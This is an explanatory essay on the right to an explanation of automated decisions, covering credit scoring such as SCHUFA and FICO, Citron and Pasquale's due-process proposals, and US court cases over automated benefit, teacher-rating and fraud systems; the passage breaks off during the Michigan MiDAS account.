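# The Right to an Explanation of Automated Decisions

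## What is an automated decision, and what would it mean to explain one?

A right to an explanation is a person's claim to learn why an automated decision about them came out as it did. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or that a human makes while relying heavily on the system's output. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job applicants, and public offices about benefits. The phrase "right to an explanation" spread around 2016, when the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, and researchers, officials and journalists announced that the law would give people such a right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disputed that reading in *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist*. The disagreement is partly about the wording of the law, but much of it arises because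 people use "explain" to mean several different things.

### From a score to a decision

Many automated decisions start from a score, a number that a system gives a person to predict their behaviour. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) mentions scores that rate people as credit risks, employees, tenants and customers. According to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a German consumer advice centre, a credit scorer calculates a score for someone new from weighted records of people whose past behaviour it already knows. An applicant's score therefore depends largely on what other people did.

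When a customer asks for a loan, the bank typically asks a credit bureau whether it has a score for them. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state data protection authority, explains that the score can affect whether the customer gets the amount they want and on what terms. Someone at the bank has to choose the cutoff for approving a loan. Since one company often computes the score and another acts on it, it is not obvious which of them makes the decision. According to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by the federation of German consumer organisations, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if it largely determines whether a contract is made.

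An invented lender makes the parts easy to see. It calculates

Score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands of euros + 5 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

and grants loans from 600 points. An applicant earns 40,000 euros, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed one payment. The sum is 500 + 80 + 15 − 40 = 555, and the lender refuses.

This formula could have two origins, and the justification for its weights depends on which one it has. A manager may have decided that a missed payment should lower the score by 40 points. In that case the formula is a hand-written rule, and anyone who wants to know why the number is 40 can ask the manager. Or an analyst may have fitted the weights to the records of past borrowers. In that case it is a statistical scorecard, and the 40 reflects how much more often people with a missed payment failed to repay.

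Germany has a real scorecard of this kind. SCHUFA, a private credit bureau with data on some 68 million people, has introduced a new score. BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, a guide for bank customers, gives the launch date as 17 March 2026. The score ranges from 100 to 999, and anyone can calculate it by adding up the points for twelve criteria. A person with no payment default on file gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. While a default remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead reports the default to the company that requested the score, which works much like a hand-written rule on top of the scorecard.

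A machine-learned model also takes its weights from past cases, but the training procedure determines how the inputs combine, and the result need not be a sum. A missed payment might lower the score a lot for an applicant who moved last year and very little for one who has lived at the same address for ten years, so no single number describes its effect. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes models with millions of interdependent values, whose full criteria may well be beyond human comprehension.

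Language models are also machine-learned, but they learn to predict text. A lender could give one the application form, the bank statements and the applicant's covering letter, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. The model doesn't need a table of points or specific training on loans to answer. Unlike a scorecard, it can write a paragraph of reasons in fluent prose. But it produces that paragraph the same way it produces the recommendation, by predicting text, so the paragraph's fluency is weak evidence that it describes what led to the result.

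### Several answers to one question

There are several correct answers to why the applicant was refused. The score was below 600. The missed payment took off 40 points, an income of 40,000 euros added only 80, and three years is a short time to have lived in one place. Someone at the lender also set the threshold at 600 rather than 550. Some of these answers are less helpful than they sound. Without the missed payment, for example, the score would have been 595, and the lender would still have refused.

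Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on philosophy and the social sciences to describe what people want when they ask such a question. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect to hear a few causes selected from many and to be able to ask follow-up questions. The reason they are given depends on the comparison. A colleague of the applicant who earns 65,000 euros but has an otherwise identical record scores 605 and gets the loan, so compared with the colleague, the applicant was refused because of income. A neighbour with the same income as the applicant also scores 605, but has spent five years at the address and missed no payments. In that comparison, the reasons for the refusal are the applicant's missed payment and having spent only two years at their address.

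What an explanation should cover also depends on who is asking. Mittelstadt and colleagues suppose that a person subject to a decision will want to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. A loan officer or caseworker who sees the score has to decide whether to follow it in this case or give weight to something the formula leaves out. A regulator will care less about one applicant than about all of them, and may ask whether missed payments really predict default or whether the points for years at an address exclude young people. According to SCL's *Automated decisions based on profiling*, a data protection authority that suspects an organisation of giving a false account can also make it demonstrate how its system processes personal data. A court usually has one case in front of it and needs reasons that it can check against the evidence and the law. A complete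 technical file might satisfy the regulator's statistician without helping the applicant understand the decision.

Wachter and colleagues sort explanations by what they explain and when they are given. A general explanation describes how a system works for everyone, including what data it takes in, how it combines them and what the result is for. An individual explanation covers one person's result, including the data that went into it and the weight each item carried. They argue that only a general explanation is logically possible before a decision, because nobody can give the reasons for a decision that has not been made. Afterwards, both are possible. They allow an exception where a model is simple or linear and its operator has disclosed it in full. The invented lender fits this exception, since anyone with the formula can work out the 555 before applying.

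SCHUFA's points table comes close to that, but only for the score. SCHUFA says banks also use other data in a credit check, so a customer who has added up the points still does not know what the bank will do. General explanations also vary in how much detail they give. For its older scores, SCHUFA described the kinds of data that could count, such as the number, type and duration of past defaults or the length of a person's credit history, but such a list does not show how much each one matters.

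People who want an individual explanation do not always get one, even where a good general explanation exists. vzbv reviewed complaints that consumers brought to advice centres between March and May 2026, just after the new score came in. One consumer in Bavaria asked SCHUFA specific questions about the calculation and got a general description. Another, in Saxony, could not tell which factors had changed the score or how to improve it. The advice centres selected striking cases, and vzbv warns that these do not show how common such problems are.

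In a third complaint, a consumer in Lower Saxony wanted SCHUFA to correct a suspected error in the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA offered to do so only if he produced an official certificate, which he would have to pay for, and he said it did not tell him where the data had come from. Such errors are a good practical reason for wanting an individual explanation. If the invented lender's applicant has lived at the address for twelve years, the correct score is 600 and the lender should have granted the loan. To discover the error, the applicant needs to see that the lender's file records three years, which the formula alone would not show.

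### Causes and justifications

Suppose the file is correct and the applicant has seen all of it, including the 15 points for three years at the address. The applicant can still ask what staying in one place has to do with repaying a loan. The answers so far gave causes, meaning whatever produced the output, but the applicant is now asking for a justification, meaning why time at an address is a good ground for the decision.

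"What does my flat have to do with my finances?" a consumer in Hesse asked about SCHUFA's scoring, in a complaint that vzbv quotes. SCHUFA has explained in detail how the current address affects the score. People get no points for the first seven months at an address, then 6 points, then more each year up to 63 in the tenth year, 75 from the fifteenth and 94 from the twentieth. Its justification for counting the address is much shorter. It says statistics show that people who have lived somewhere for only a short time have a higher risk of payment difficulties.

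If that is true, it is a reason for having the criterion. It is a reason about groups, however. Someone who moves next door after twenty years loses 94 points, roughly a tenth of the whole scale, and has presumably not become a worse payer over the weekend. One can think that lenders may go by the averages because they have little else to go by, or that a person should not pay for a pattern in other people's behaviour. More detail about how SCHUFA awards the points will not decide between these views. (Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call a model nonintuitive when people can state its rules but the rules make no apparent sense as grounds for the decision.)

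A stated reason can also justify a decision without explaining it. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan out of dislike for the applicant's accent, but writes "missed payment" on the form. A missed payment may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it did not produce this refusal. The explanation on the form lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. A reader cannot tell this from the form, because it would look the same if the missed payment had been the real reason.

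### Why some decisions are hard to explain

The invented lender uses a one-line formula and has no reason to hide it. With many real systems, the person who receives the result has little idea how the system got it from the data. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced this opacity to three sources, which need different remedies.

Secrecy is the simplest of them. Firms and public bodies keep their rules secret to protect them from competitors or from people who would game them. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) reports that SCHUFA's scoring method was long a closely guarded trade secret. Since 20 November 2026, the company has had to disclose what influences its score most. Disclosure can also be partial. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports, citing research by the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, that SCHUFA has offered lenders a separate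 mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Lenders query it about 300 times a week, and some large customers can get data from a pool of 40 further criteria. The headline of ntv's *Bericht* (2026) called these scores "invisible". SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. That may well be so, but the twelve criteria for the published score don't explain the mortgage score to a home buyer.

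Burrell's next source of opacity is a lack of technical training. Most people cannot read program code or a statistical model, so a bank could publish everything and most of its customers would gain nothing from it. An expert who reads the material on the public's behalf can help, as can a system that takes less expertise to understand. SCHUFA made its system somewhat easier to understand when it cut its criteria from around 100, by Hesse's count, to twelve with whole-number points.

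The last source, complexity, remains even when the owner has disclosed everything and the reader is an expert. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes systems whose ability to decide emerges from the interaction of code with complex training data, and which typically even their designers do not understand. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too many and too entangled for a person to grasp. An operator can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model, or it can keep the complex one and add a post-hoc explanation, produced afterwards by a second method. A common method fits a small, readable model to the large one's behaviour around a single case. This approximation may be accurate for that case and wrong for others only slightly different. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare it to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers because they know where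 it stops working. A refused applicant who receives the approximation as "the explanation" usually cannot tell where it stops working.

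## Why did Citron and Pasquale ask for due process for automated scores?

American courts dealt with unexplained decisions by government offices long before lenders used machine learning. The US Constitution forbids the state to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process, the part of this rule about how the state decides, requires the state to give notice and a fair chance to be heard before it takes away liberty or property. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale proposed similar duties for companies that score people. Six years earlier, Citron had argued for due process in decisions made by government computers, based on two Supreme Court rulings about benefits.

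### The law on losing a benefit

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City objected that the authorities could stop their payments before giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court agreed that the agency must hold the hearing first, because a family that loses its welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while it appeals. Recipients can present evidence at the hearing and cross-examine the witnesses against them, and the person who decides must be impartial.

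A hearing is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to answer. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron explains that proper notice covers the issues, the agency's evidence and how it reaches its decision. Someone told only that their benefits will end next month can't know whether to bring payslips or a copy of the regulations to the hearing.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide when a person should get more procedure. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the extra procedure is to prevent a mistake, and the government's interests, including the cost. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and wanted a hearing before the cut-off. The Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, were not based on financial need, so a wrongful cut would usually do less damage.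 It also thought that most such cases depended on doctors' written reports, to which an oral hearing would add little, and that holding hearings for everyone before a cut-off would be expensive.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Administrative law has separate safeguards for decisions about individuals and for general rules. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver should get a hearing on a special tax, because the city had based it on their particular situations. Seven years later it refused a hearing on an across-the-board tax, since not everyone can have a direct say in a rule that covers so many people. Agencies making general rules usually have to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to them.

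Citron argues that software combines these two kinds of decision. Programmers have to turn a law into code, and their errors and omissions change the rule for everyone, though nobody proposed the change or commented on it. The computer then applies the changed rule to one person's case. To show why programmers might be tempted to simplify a law, she describes a federal rule that limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps. It had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer who coded only the three-month limit would in effect have repealed the exceptions.

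Citron's main evidence is the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which the state launched in September 2004 to work out who could get Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare. State programmers wrote the policies into tables of rules, and a contractor built the software that applied them. Citron reports that by April 2007, programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system. Her source is release notes in which they recorded their corrections. She had asked for the tables and accompanying notes, but received only the corrections. The figure therefore includes only mistakes that somebody noticed, and each incorrect rule could have affected a handful of people or thousands.

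CBMS refused Medicaid to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in no federal or state law. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and programmers fixed it in March 2007. Other rules wrongly denied Medicaid to pregnant women, or food stamps to people with past drug problems. The system also made mistakes in claimants' favor, such as giving food stamps to college students who didn't work the required twenty hours a week. Before CBMS launched, about 2.9% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong. A year later the rate was 7.4%, against a national average of 5.5%.

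Human caseworkers reviewed these decisions and made them final. Citron attributes their failure to stop the errors largely to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for information that might contradict it. That is probably only part of the explanation in Colorado, where caseworkers distrusted the computer but couldn't change its rules. They knew about many of the faults and typed in fictitious data to get around them, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds.

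Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's house and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, and a stay with someone else doesn't change that if it lasts less than ninety days. The caseworker enters her details and answers whether she is a "beggar", a question that CBMS really included, and the system classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood her account of the stay, or a programmer may have excluded everyone who stays with relatives. The "beggar" question, which had no basis in federal or state policy, may also have affected the result. The woman has no way to find out what went wrong. If the caseworker got the facts wrong, she needs a hearing to correct them, but if the software applied a new rule, that rule should have gone through public comment.

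### Who pays to read the code?

An expert could examine the software for her, but Citron expects courts to refuse this under *Mathews* because of the expense. She thinks the usual calculation is misleading here. Suppose, with invented figures, that a claimant could lose $3,000, that an expert charges $60,000, and that the expert has a one-in-ten chance of finding a wrong rule behind the decision. For this claimant alone the examination is worth

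0.1 × $3,000 = $300

and no court would order it. But suppose that the same rule would also take $3,000 each from 4,999 other people, and that programmers would correct it for all of them. The examination is then worth

0.1 × $3,000 × 5,000 = $1.5 million

which is 25 times its price. Rules can misfire on this scale. According to a class action filed in 2007, California's benefits system cancelled Medicaid for over five thousand people because they had not gone through a yearly review, which the law did not require of them.

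Ordinary hearings cost money each time they are held. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), full hearings for the nine suspended pupils would have been fairly cheap, but the Supreme Court considered the expense of holding them for every pupil suspended in future. An agency, however, pays only once to find a software error, and the correction then costs almost nothing to apply. Citron therefore wants courts to count the benefit to later cases as well. This is difficult because a judge would have to estimate how likely an error is and how many people it affects before anyone has read the code.

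Citron's other remedies would reduce the need for that guess. She argued that every system should keep an audit trail, a log of the facts and rules behind each small step of a decision and of who entered the facts. The designers of CBMS could have included one but chose not to. With an audit trail, the agency could have told the woman that it had refused her homeless status because of the two weeks at her sister's, and she could have pointed to the ninety-day rule.

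Citron also proposes training hearing officers to expect computer errors and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's decision. Disqualifying biased officers, the usual remedy, would not help much if almost everyone tends to trust computers. She cites evidence from aviation psychology that training makes people check automated suggestions more carefully. Pilots can often compare one instrument with another, but hearing officers need an audit trail to check a computer's decision, so the training depends on having one.

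To make up for the missing public comment, Citron wants agencies to make the source code public, so that outsiders can see which policies it contains. She allows exceptions for systems such as the "No Fly" list, where security may matter more. She also wants independent policy experts to write test cases, including unusual ones, with known correct answers. Agencies would run these tests before launch and whenever a policy changes. Colorado had piloted CBMS in a few counties for twenty days. Finally, she says agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as whether someone has extenuating circumstances that no programmer could foresee.

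All of this suits hand-written rules. A tester can find an error in Colorado's code by comparing it with the Medicaid statute. It is much less clear what would count as an error in a credit score, because no statute sets how many points a late payment should take off.

### The case against the credit score

Citron and Pasquale examined credit scores in 2014 partly because the law already regulated them. The company now called FICO devised its three-digit score, which runs from 300 to 850, in 1956. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets Americans inspect their credit records and demand corrections. A 2003 law added a right to see the score itself, for a fee, along with four "key factors" behind it. Citron and Pasquale found this modest duty to explain close to useless.

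Citron and Pasquale first complain that credit scores are opaque. A consumer might learn that the key factors in their score included "type of bank accounts" or "too many revolving accounts", but the law did not require anyone to reveal how much each factor mattered. People with high scores often had the same factors on their lists. FICO announced the relative weight of broad categories, including how much of their available credit people use, but outsiders could not tell whether using 25% of a credit limit was better or worse than using 15%. Someone with a debt sixty days overdue could not know whether paying it off would raise their score.

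Citron and Pasquale also call the scores arbitrary. In a study of 500,000 files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three big credit bureaus. If all three were trying to measure the same risk, at least one of them must often have been badly wrong. But the formulas may not have been at fault. The bureaus later adopted a shared scoring system, VantageScore, and according to a magazine article that Citron and Pasquale cite, 70% of the spread remained. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from differences between the bureaus' files, in which case people would gain more from checking their files than from reading the formula. The other example is weaker. One homeowner reportedly lost 40 points after asking his mortgage company to prove that it had a right to his payments. Citron and Pasquale admit that one can dismiss any such case as an outlier,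 but they point to twenty years of complaints.

Citron and Pasquale's last charge is disparate impact, which means that a rule disadvantages a group without mentioning it. If a formula marks down people in low-paid service jobs, and most of them belong to racial minorities, it will lower minority applicants' scores whatever its designers intended. The article's evidence comes largely from insurers that used credit data. A 2003 report to Ohio's civil rights commission concluded that the practice very likely disadvantaged poor and minority residents. The insurer Allstate agreed to a multi-million-dollar settlement of claims that its scoring discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers, and let the plaintiffs' experts criticise its future models. The settlement did not establish that Allstate had discriminated, and Citron and Pasquale say they would need the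 code and the programmers' notes to be certain.

A score can also help cause what it predicts. A lender charges a low-scoring borrower more, the higher payments make default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm the score. Discrimination can have a similar effect, because people whom employers or lenders have treated unfairly find it harder to pay their bills, and the formula counts their late payments as neutral evidence. Citron and Pasquale therefore think that accuracy is not a sufficient defence of such a score and that it needs a moral justification.

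### What regulators and individuals would get

The proposals cover scoring from the raw data to the final decision. Once a firm has collected data on more than 2,000 people, those people should be able to inspect and correct their data and find out where it came from. Ideally, the calculation would be public. When a scorer passes a score or data to someone else, the person concerned should be told. In sensitive areas such as employment, insurance and health care, scoring systems should need a licence and undergo audits. Private bodies licensed by government agencies could issue these licences. The licensing bodies could also exclude certain data altogether, such as the lists data brokers were selling of rape victims, AIDS patients and parents whose child had died in a car crash.

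The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would be the main regulator for credit scores. Its technologists would get the datasets, the source code and the programmers' notes on the variables and correlations they had used. The technologists would run invented cases through the system, much as Citron had suggested for benefits software, and look for patterns linked to race, nationality, sex or sexual orientation. The FTC would then report on the system's faults and could recommend changes.

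Individuals would get notice and a chance to challenge the score. Citron and Pasquale again rely on audit trails, which would record the correlations and inferences behind each prediction. This is harder than in Colorado, where a log of CBMS could show which rule the system had applied to which fact. An applicant might learn nothing useful from the log of an inscrutable model, even if it were complete. Someone would have to interpret it, and Citron and Pasquale suggest neutral experts for the job, although mainly to protect trade secrets.

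Citron and Pasquale also want people to be able to test how changes to their credit history would affect their score. They give the example of a woman with a bill that is thirty days overdue. She could take out an expensive payday loan now or earn the money through overtime and pay in forty days. The loan may be worth it if leaving a bill unpaid for sixty days would lower her score by 100 points, but probably not if it would lower it by only five. Canada already had a similar online test for immigration, which showed applicants how much learning French or getting a graduate degree would help. Credit bureaus might object that their formulas change too often for such forecasts. Citron and Pasquale answer that the bureaus could at least make the calculations with old versions of the software, such as those in use on three past dates.

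Explaining a decision to the person it affects is only part of this scheme. The FTC could discover that a score penalised women even if none of the women scored had ever understood it. A licensing body could keep the list of rape victims out of hiring scores before any applicant had a reason to complain. The woman with the overdue bill would learn what to do, but not why sixty days should lower her score by 100 points. Explanations matter in the scheme mostly because people can use them to contest a result, which requires someone with the power to change it.

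### Private companies are not the state

The Due Process Clause binds the government. FICO and the credit bureaus are not "state actors", the legal term for those the clause binds, and Citron and Pasquale concede that current law does not require them to give full due process. Credit scoring also differs from *Goldberg* because the plaintiffs there were legally entitled to welfare if they met the conditions, while hardly anyone is legally entitled to a loan.

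They reply that the values behind due process, such as accuracy and participation, should still guide the law on private scores. Scorers decide who gets a home or a job, and much of their business depends on state support for housing finance. In 1995, for example, the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac announced that borrowers needed a score of at least 660 for their loans to count as prime. The comparison with government is most convincing when many lenders use the same score, because a borrower can get away from a loan officer who dislikes them by going to another bank, but can't get away from a low score that way. It is less convincing for a small lender that uses its own formula and risks its own money.

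Since the Constitution doesn't require the scheme, most of it needs new legislation. Citron and Pasquale did not expect Congress to pass it soon, but wanted a plan ready for when the chance came. They thought the FTC could start by using its existing power over "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which outweighs the benefits. In 2008 the FTC had used this power against CompuCredit, a credit card company. It accused the company of reducing people's credit using an undisclosed scoring model that penalised them for using their cards for things like marriage counselling.

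Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, reached a similar proposal from privacy law. They too wanted to extend due process to private companies by analogy, so that people a company judges by their data would have rights like those of people a court judges, including a right to see and contest the evidence. They worried that companies can now infer facts they never collected. The retailer Target, for example, predicted from purchases which customers were pregnant. Because it had not obtained this information from anyone, privacy law did not require it to notify the customers or ask for their consent.

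Crawford and Schultz call the result a predictive privacy harm, and it can occur even if the prediction is correct. That makes their proposal broader in one respect, because a right to correct errors would not help a teenager whom Target has correctly identified as pregnant. They also describe lenders that use predictions to decide who sees an advertisement for a loan. People whom the lender screens out never apply, so there is no refusal to explain. Citron and Pasquale acknowledge a related problem, that nobody can challenge a score they have never heard of, and suggest that the FTC or Congress could force companies to reveal hidden scoring systems. But it is hard to say when a company that updates its guesses with every purchase should give notice, as Crawford and Schultz themselves point out.

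### Gaming and trade secrets

Credit bureaus object that people will game a score once they know how it works. Citron and Pasquale accept that this can happen. If people learned that four credit accounts was the ideal number, those desperate for a loan would be the most likely to arrange to have four, and having four would no longer predict much. They think the danger is small for most credit data, because paying bills on time for years is much harder to fake than links meant to push a website up in search results. They also found no adequate evidence for the bureaus' fears.

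How much gaming matters depends on the criterion. A person who pays bills on time to raise their score has also become a better borrower, so the lender loses nothing. Opening a fourth account changes the score without changing the risk. SCHUFA's points for years at an address fall in between. Nobody can fake twenty years in one flat, but someone might put off a sensible move to keep the points. A regulator could reasonably treat these criteria differently and let a scorer keep a few easily manipulated details from the public.

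Trade secrets raise a separate problem, since a competitor might copy a published formula. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Transparent Predictions* (2013) that telling the public what kinds of data go into a prediction carries little social risk, except, usually, where the government keeps the datasets secret. Citron and Pasquale use his argument to support disclosing the data, and ideally they would make the logic of the scores public too. They judge that the threat secret scoring poses to human dignity outweighs the commercial interest in secrecy. They add that a scorer's advantage probably lies in the amount of data it holds, which a competitor could not reconstruct from the formula. If so, publication would harm the scorer less than it fears.

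Citron and Pasquale cite in a footnote a critic of public formulas, who predicted that banks would respond by developing more scores of their own, which consumers could not see at all. This is a serious objection to any law that covers only the best-known score, because it would miss others, such as SCHUFA's separate score for mortgages. Citron and Pasquale's rules would have to apply to every score a lender uses, including those it builds itself.

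If a scorer can show that publicity would do real harm, Citron and Pasquale would let it keep the details of its scoring secret from the public, but not from the FTC or outside experts who promise confidentiality. In an individual dispute, a neutral expert could check the audit trail for mistakes or illegitimate criteria such as race. The applicant could then find out that the score was wrong and have it corrected, without learning how the formula works.

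## What have courts required when governments automate decisions?

Citron expected judges to think it too expensive to let one claimant examine an agency's software. Since then, American judges have mostly asked the narrower question of whether the people affected could find out enough to show that a result was wrong. When they could not, judges have ordered clearer notices, made scoring booklets available and stopped agencies from using certain tools. No judge in the cases below made a company publish its source code.

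### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by their pupils' progress in standardised tests. A software company, SAS, compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five categories. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It got rid of between 20% and 25% of them in each of three school years.

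Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014, as Education Week (2017) reported. Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to them and the share of each pupil's teaching credited to them. They could not see the software or most of the test data. The district could not see them either, because SAS treated its methods as trade secrets. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted that the teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher and still failed to reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

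The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found cocaine in their urine. The samples had been destroyed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court ruled that this denied them due process. The Houston judge thought teachers likewise needed a chance to test their scores for themselves. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if a public body could not use a secret formula fairly, it should drop the policy and leave the company's secret intact.

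The judge defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, and teachers could demand to check that calculation. They lost on the separate issue of whether the method measured good teaching. The Constitution only requires such a policy to be a rational way of pursuing a legitimate aim, and the judge held that governments may use "blunt tools", so teachers could not demand a convincing reason for being judged by their scores.

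The judge decided only that the teachers' procedural claim could go to trial, but the trial never took place. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed in a settlement to restrict its use of such scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

### Disability budgets in Idaho

The Idaho case involved a much simpler formula. The state's Medicaid programme pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. An assessor records how much help someone needs with tasks such as eating and dressing, and software turns the answers into an annual budget. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and then made further adjustments.

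When Idaho cut people's Medicaid budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why, although the calculation was simple enough for anyone to follow. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes Judge Lynn Winmill's complaint that people had received only a "general explanation that several factors may have affected their individual budget". He wanted the state to tell each person which factors had lowered their budget. An appeals court agreed with him in 2015.

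The state tried again with a form that had a box the assessor could tick to show that she had "observed or verified" a change. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected this version too. If the assessor relied on someone else's word that a man had got better at dressing himself, and only ticked the box, the man would not know what he had to rebut. Judge Winmill suggested separate boxes for what she had seen and what she had verified, with a line to explain how she verified it.

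The budgets would have been unreliable even with a perfect notice. The state built its formula from only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with. It discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong, and many others because they lacked essential data or did not match its files. One participant supposedly had a budget of $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was still large enough, but Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too. The state itself estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand on request, they raised 62% of them, though people with unusually bad budgets were presumably the most likely to ask.

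People also had great difficulty appealing. A manager could raise a budget only for reasons of "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and she did not have to explain a refusal. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody to prepare their appeals. The state also banned the assessor's scoring booklet from hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, even though a few points in it could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

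Winmill used the *Mathews* test to weigh the publisher's losses against the risk of mistakes, and decided that people must be able to use the relevant pages at a hearing. A confidentiality order could protect the publisher. He also told the state to find every participant a competent helper before confirming a cut, to define "health and safety", and to improve the formula and test it regularly.

The parties settled, and Idaho promised a new system, which both sides hoped to have by 2019. The state chose another assessment, whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reported that a judge had told Idaho to disclose the manual or find another supplier. According to the ruling, as quoted in *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (ACLU of Idaho, 2025), deciding budgets with a manual that people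 could not see "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

In March 2025, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for postponing the launch of its new system without asking him. He did not fault the state for choosing a tool with a secret manual, a problem that nobody, including the plaintiffs' lawyers, seemed to have foreseen. He ordered the state to pay a year of the plaintiffs' lawyers' monitoring fees and remarked that federal courts are not at their best when they supervise reforms like this one. Idaho still had no fair new system in late 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Participants have still gained substantially from the case, because the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare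 promises in *About the KW Lawsuit* that, until the new system is ready, each person's budget will stay at the highest level it has reached since July 2011.

### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home help a disabled person on Medicaid should get. The state replaced their judgement with an algorithm in January 2016, and almost half of the people in the programme lost hours, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented some of them, says in *ARChoices* that the official in charge and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm.

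Lawyers challenged the algorithm in two ways, matching Citron's distinction between decisions about individuals and general rules. In a 2016 federal case, a judge found the notices to individuals inadequate. He ordered the state to explain in plain terms why it was reducing someone's care, to refer to the method where relevant, and to be as specific as it reasonably could about the person's health.

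The other case, in a state court, was about how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The court ruled in May 2018 that the public notice of the new rule had not described what was changing or how significant the change was, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. This helped people who had never appealed, and the judge did not have to decide whether any particular person had received too few hours.

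But an agency can fix a procedural fault and keep the same formula. The department promptly issued an emergency rule. The judge held the department in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding in 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

By then Arkansas had moved to a different assessment, and three people sued over it. The state had reduced or stopped their care while their appeals were pending, which the rules forbid, and they went without that care for two to three months. The department called this a mistake. One of the three also complained that her notice did not explain the cut. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit refused to dismiss their claims in 2022, and the department settled for $460,000 the next year, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000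 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). The department also promised changes to prevent improper cuts.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for fraud in benefit claims. It compared what claimants had reported with their employers' records. One of its methods was to spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over all thirteen weeks. If someone earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job, the system would assign $600 to every week, so an honest report of no earnings in the tenth week would appear false.

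The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without staff review. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, so a person who had received $2,000 would owe $10,000 before interest. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

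The agency's own reviews found that most of the fraud findings were wrong. It first examined 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and reversed 93% of them. A larger review, which it reported in 2017, put the error rate at about 85% for some 40,000 automated findings. Human involvement seems to have helped, but 44% of the findings in which staff took some part still wrongly labelled people as fraudsters.

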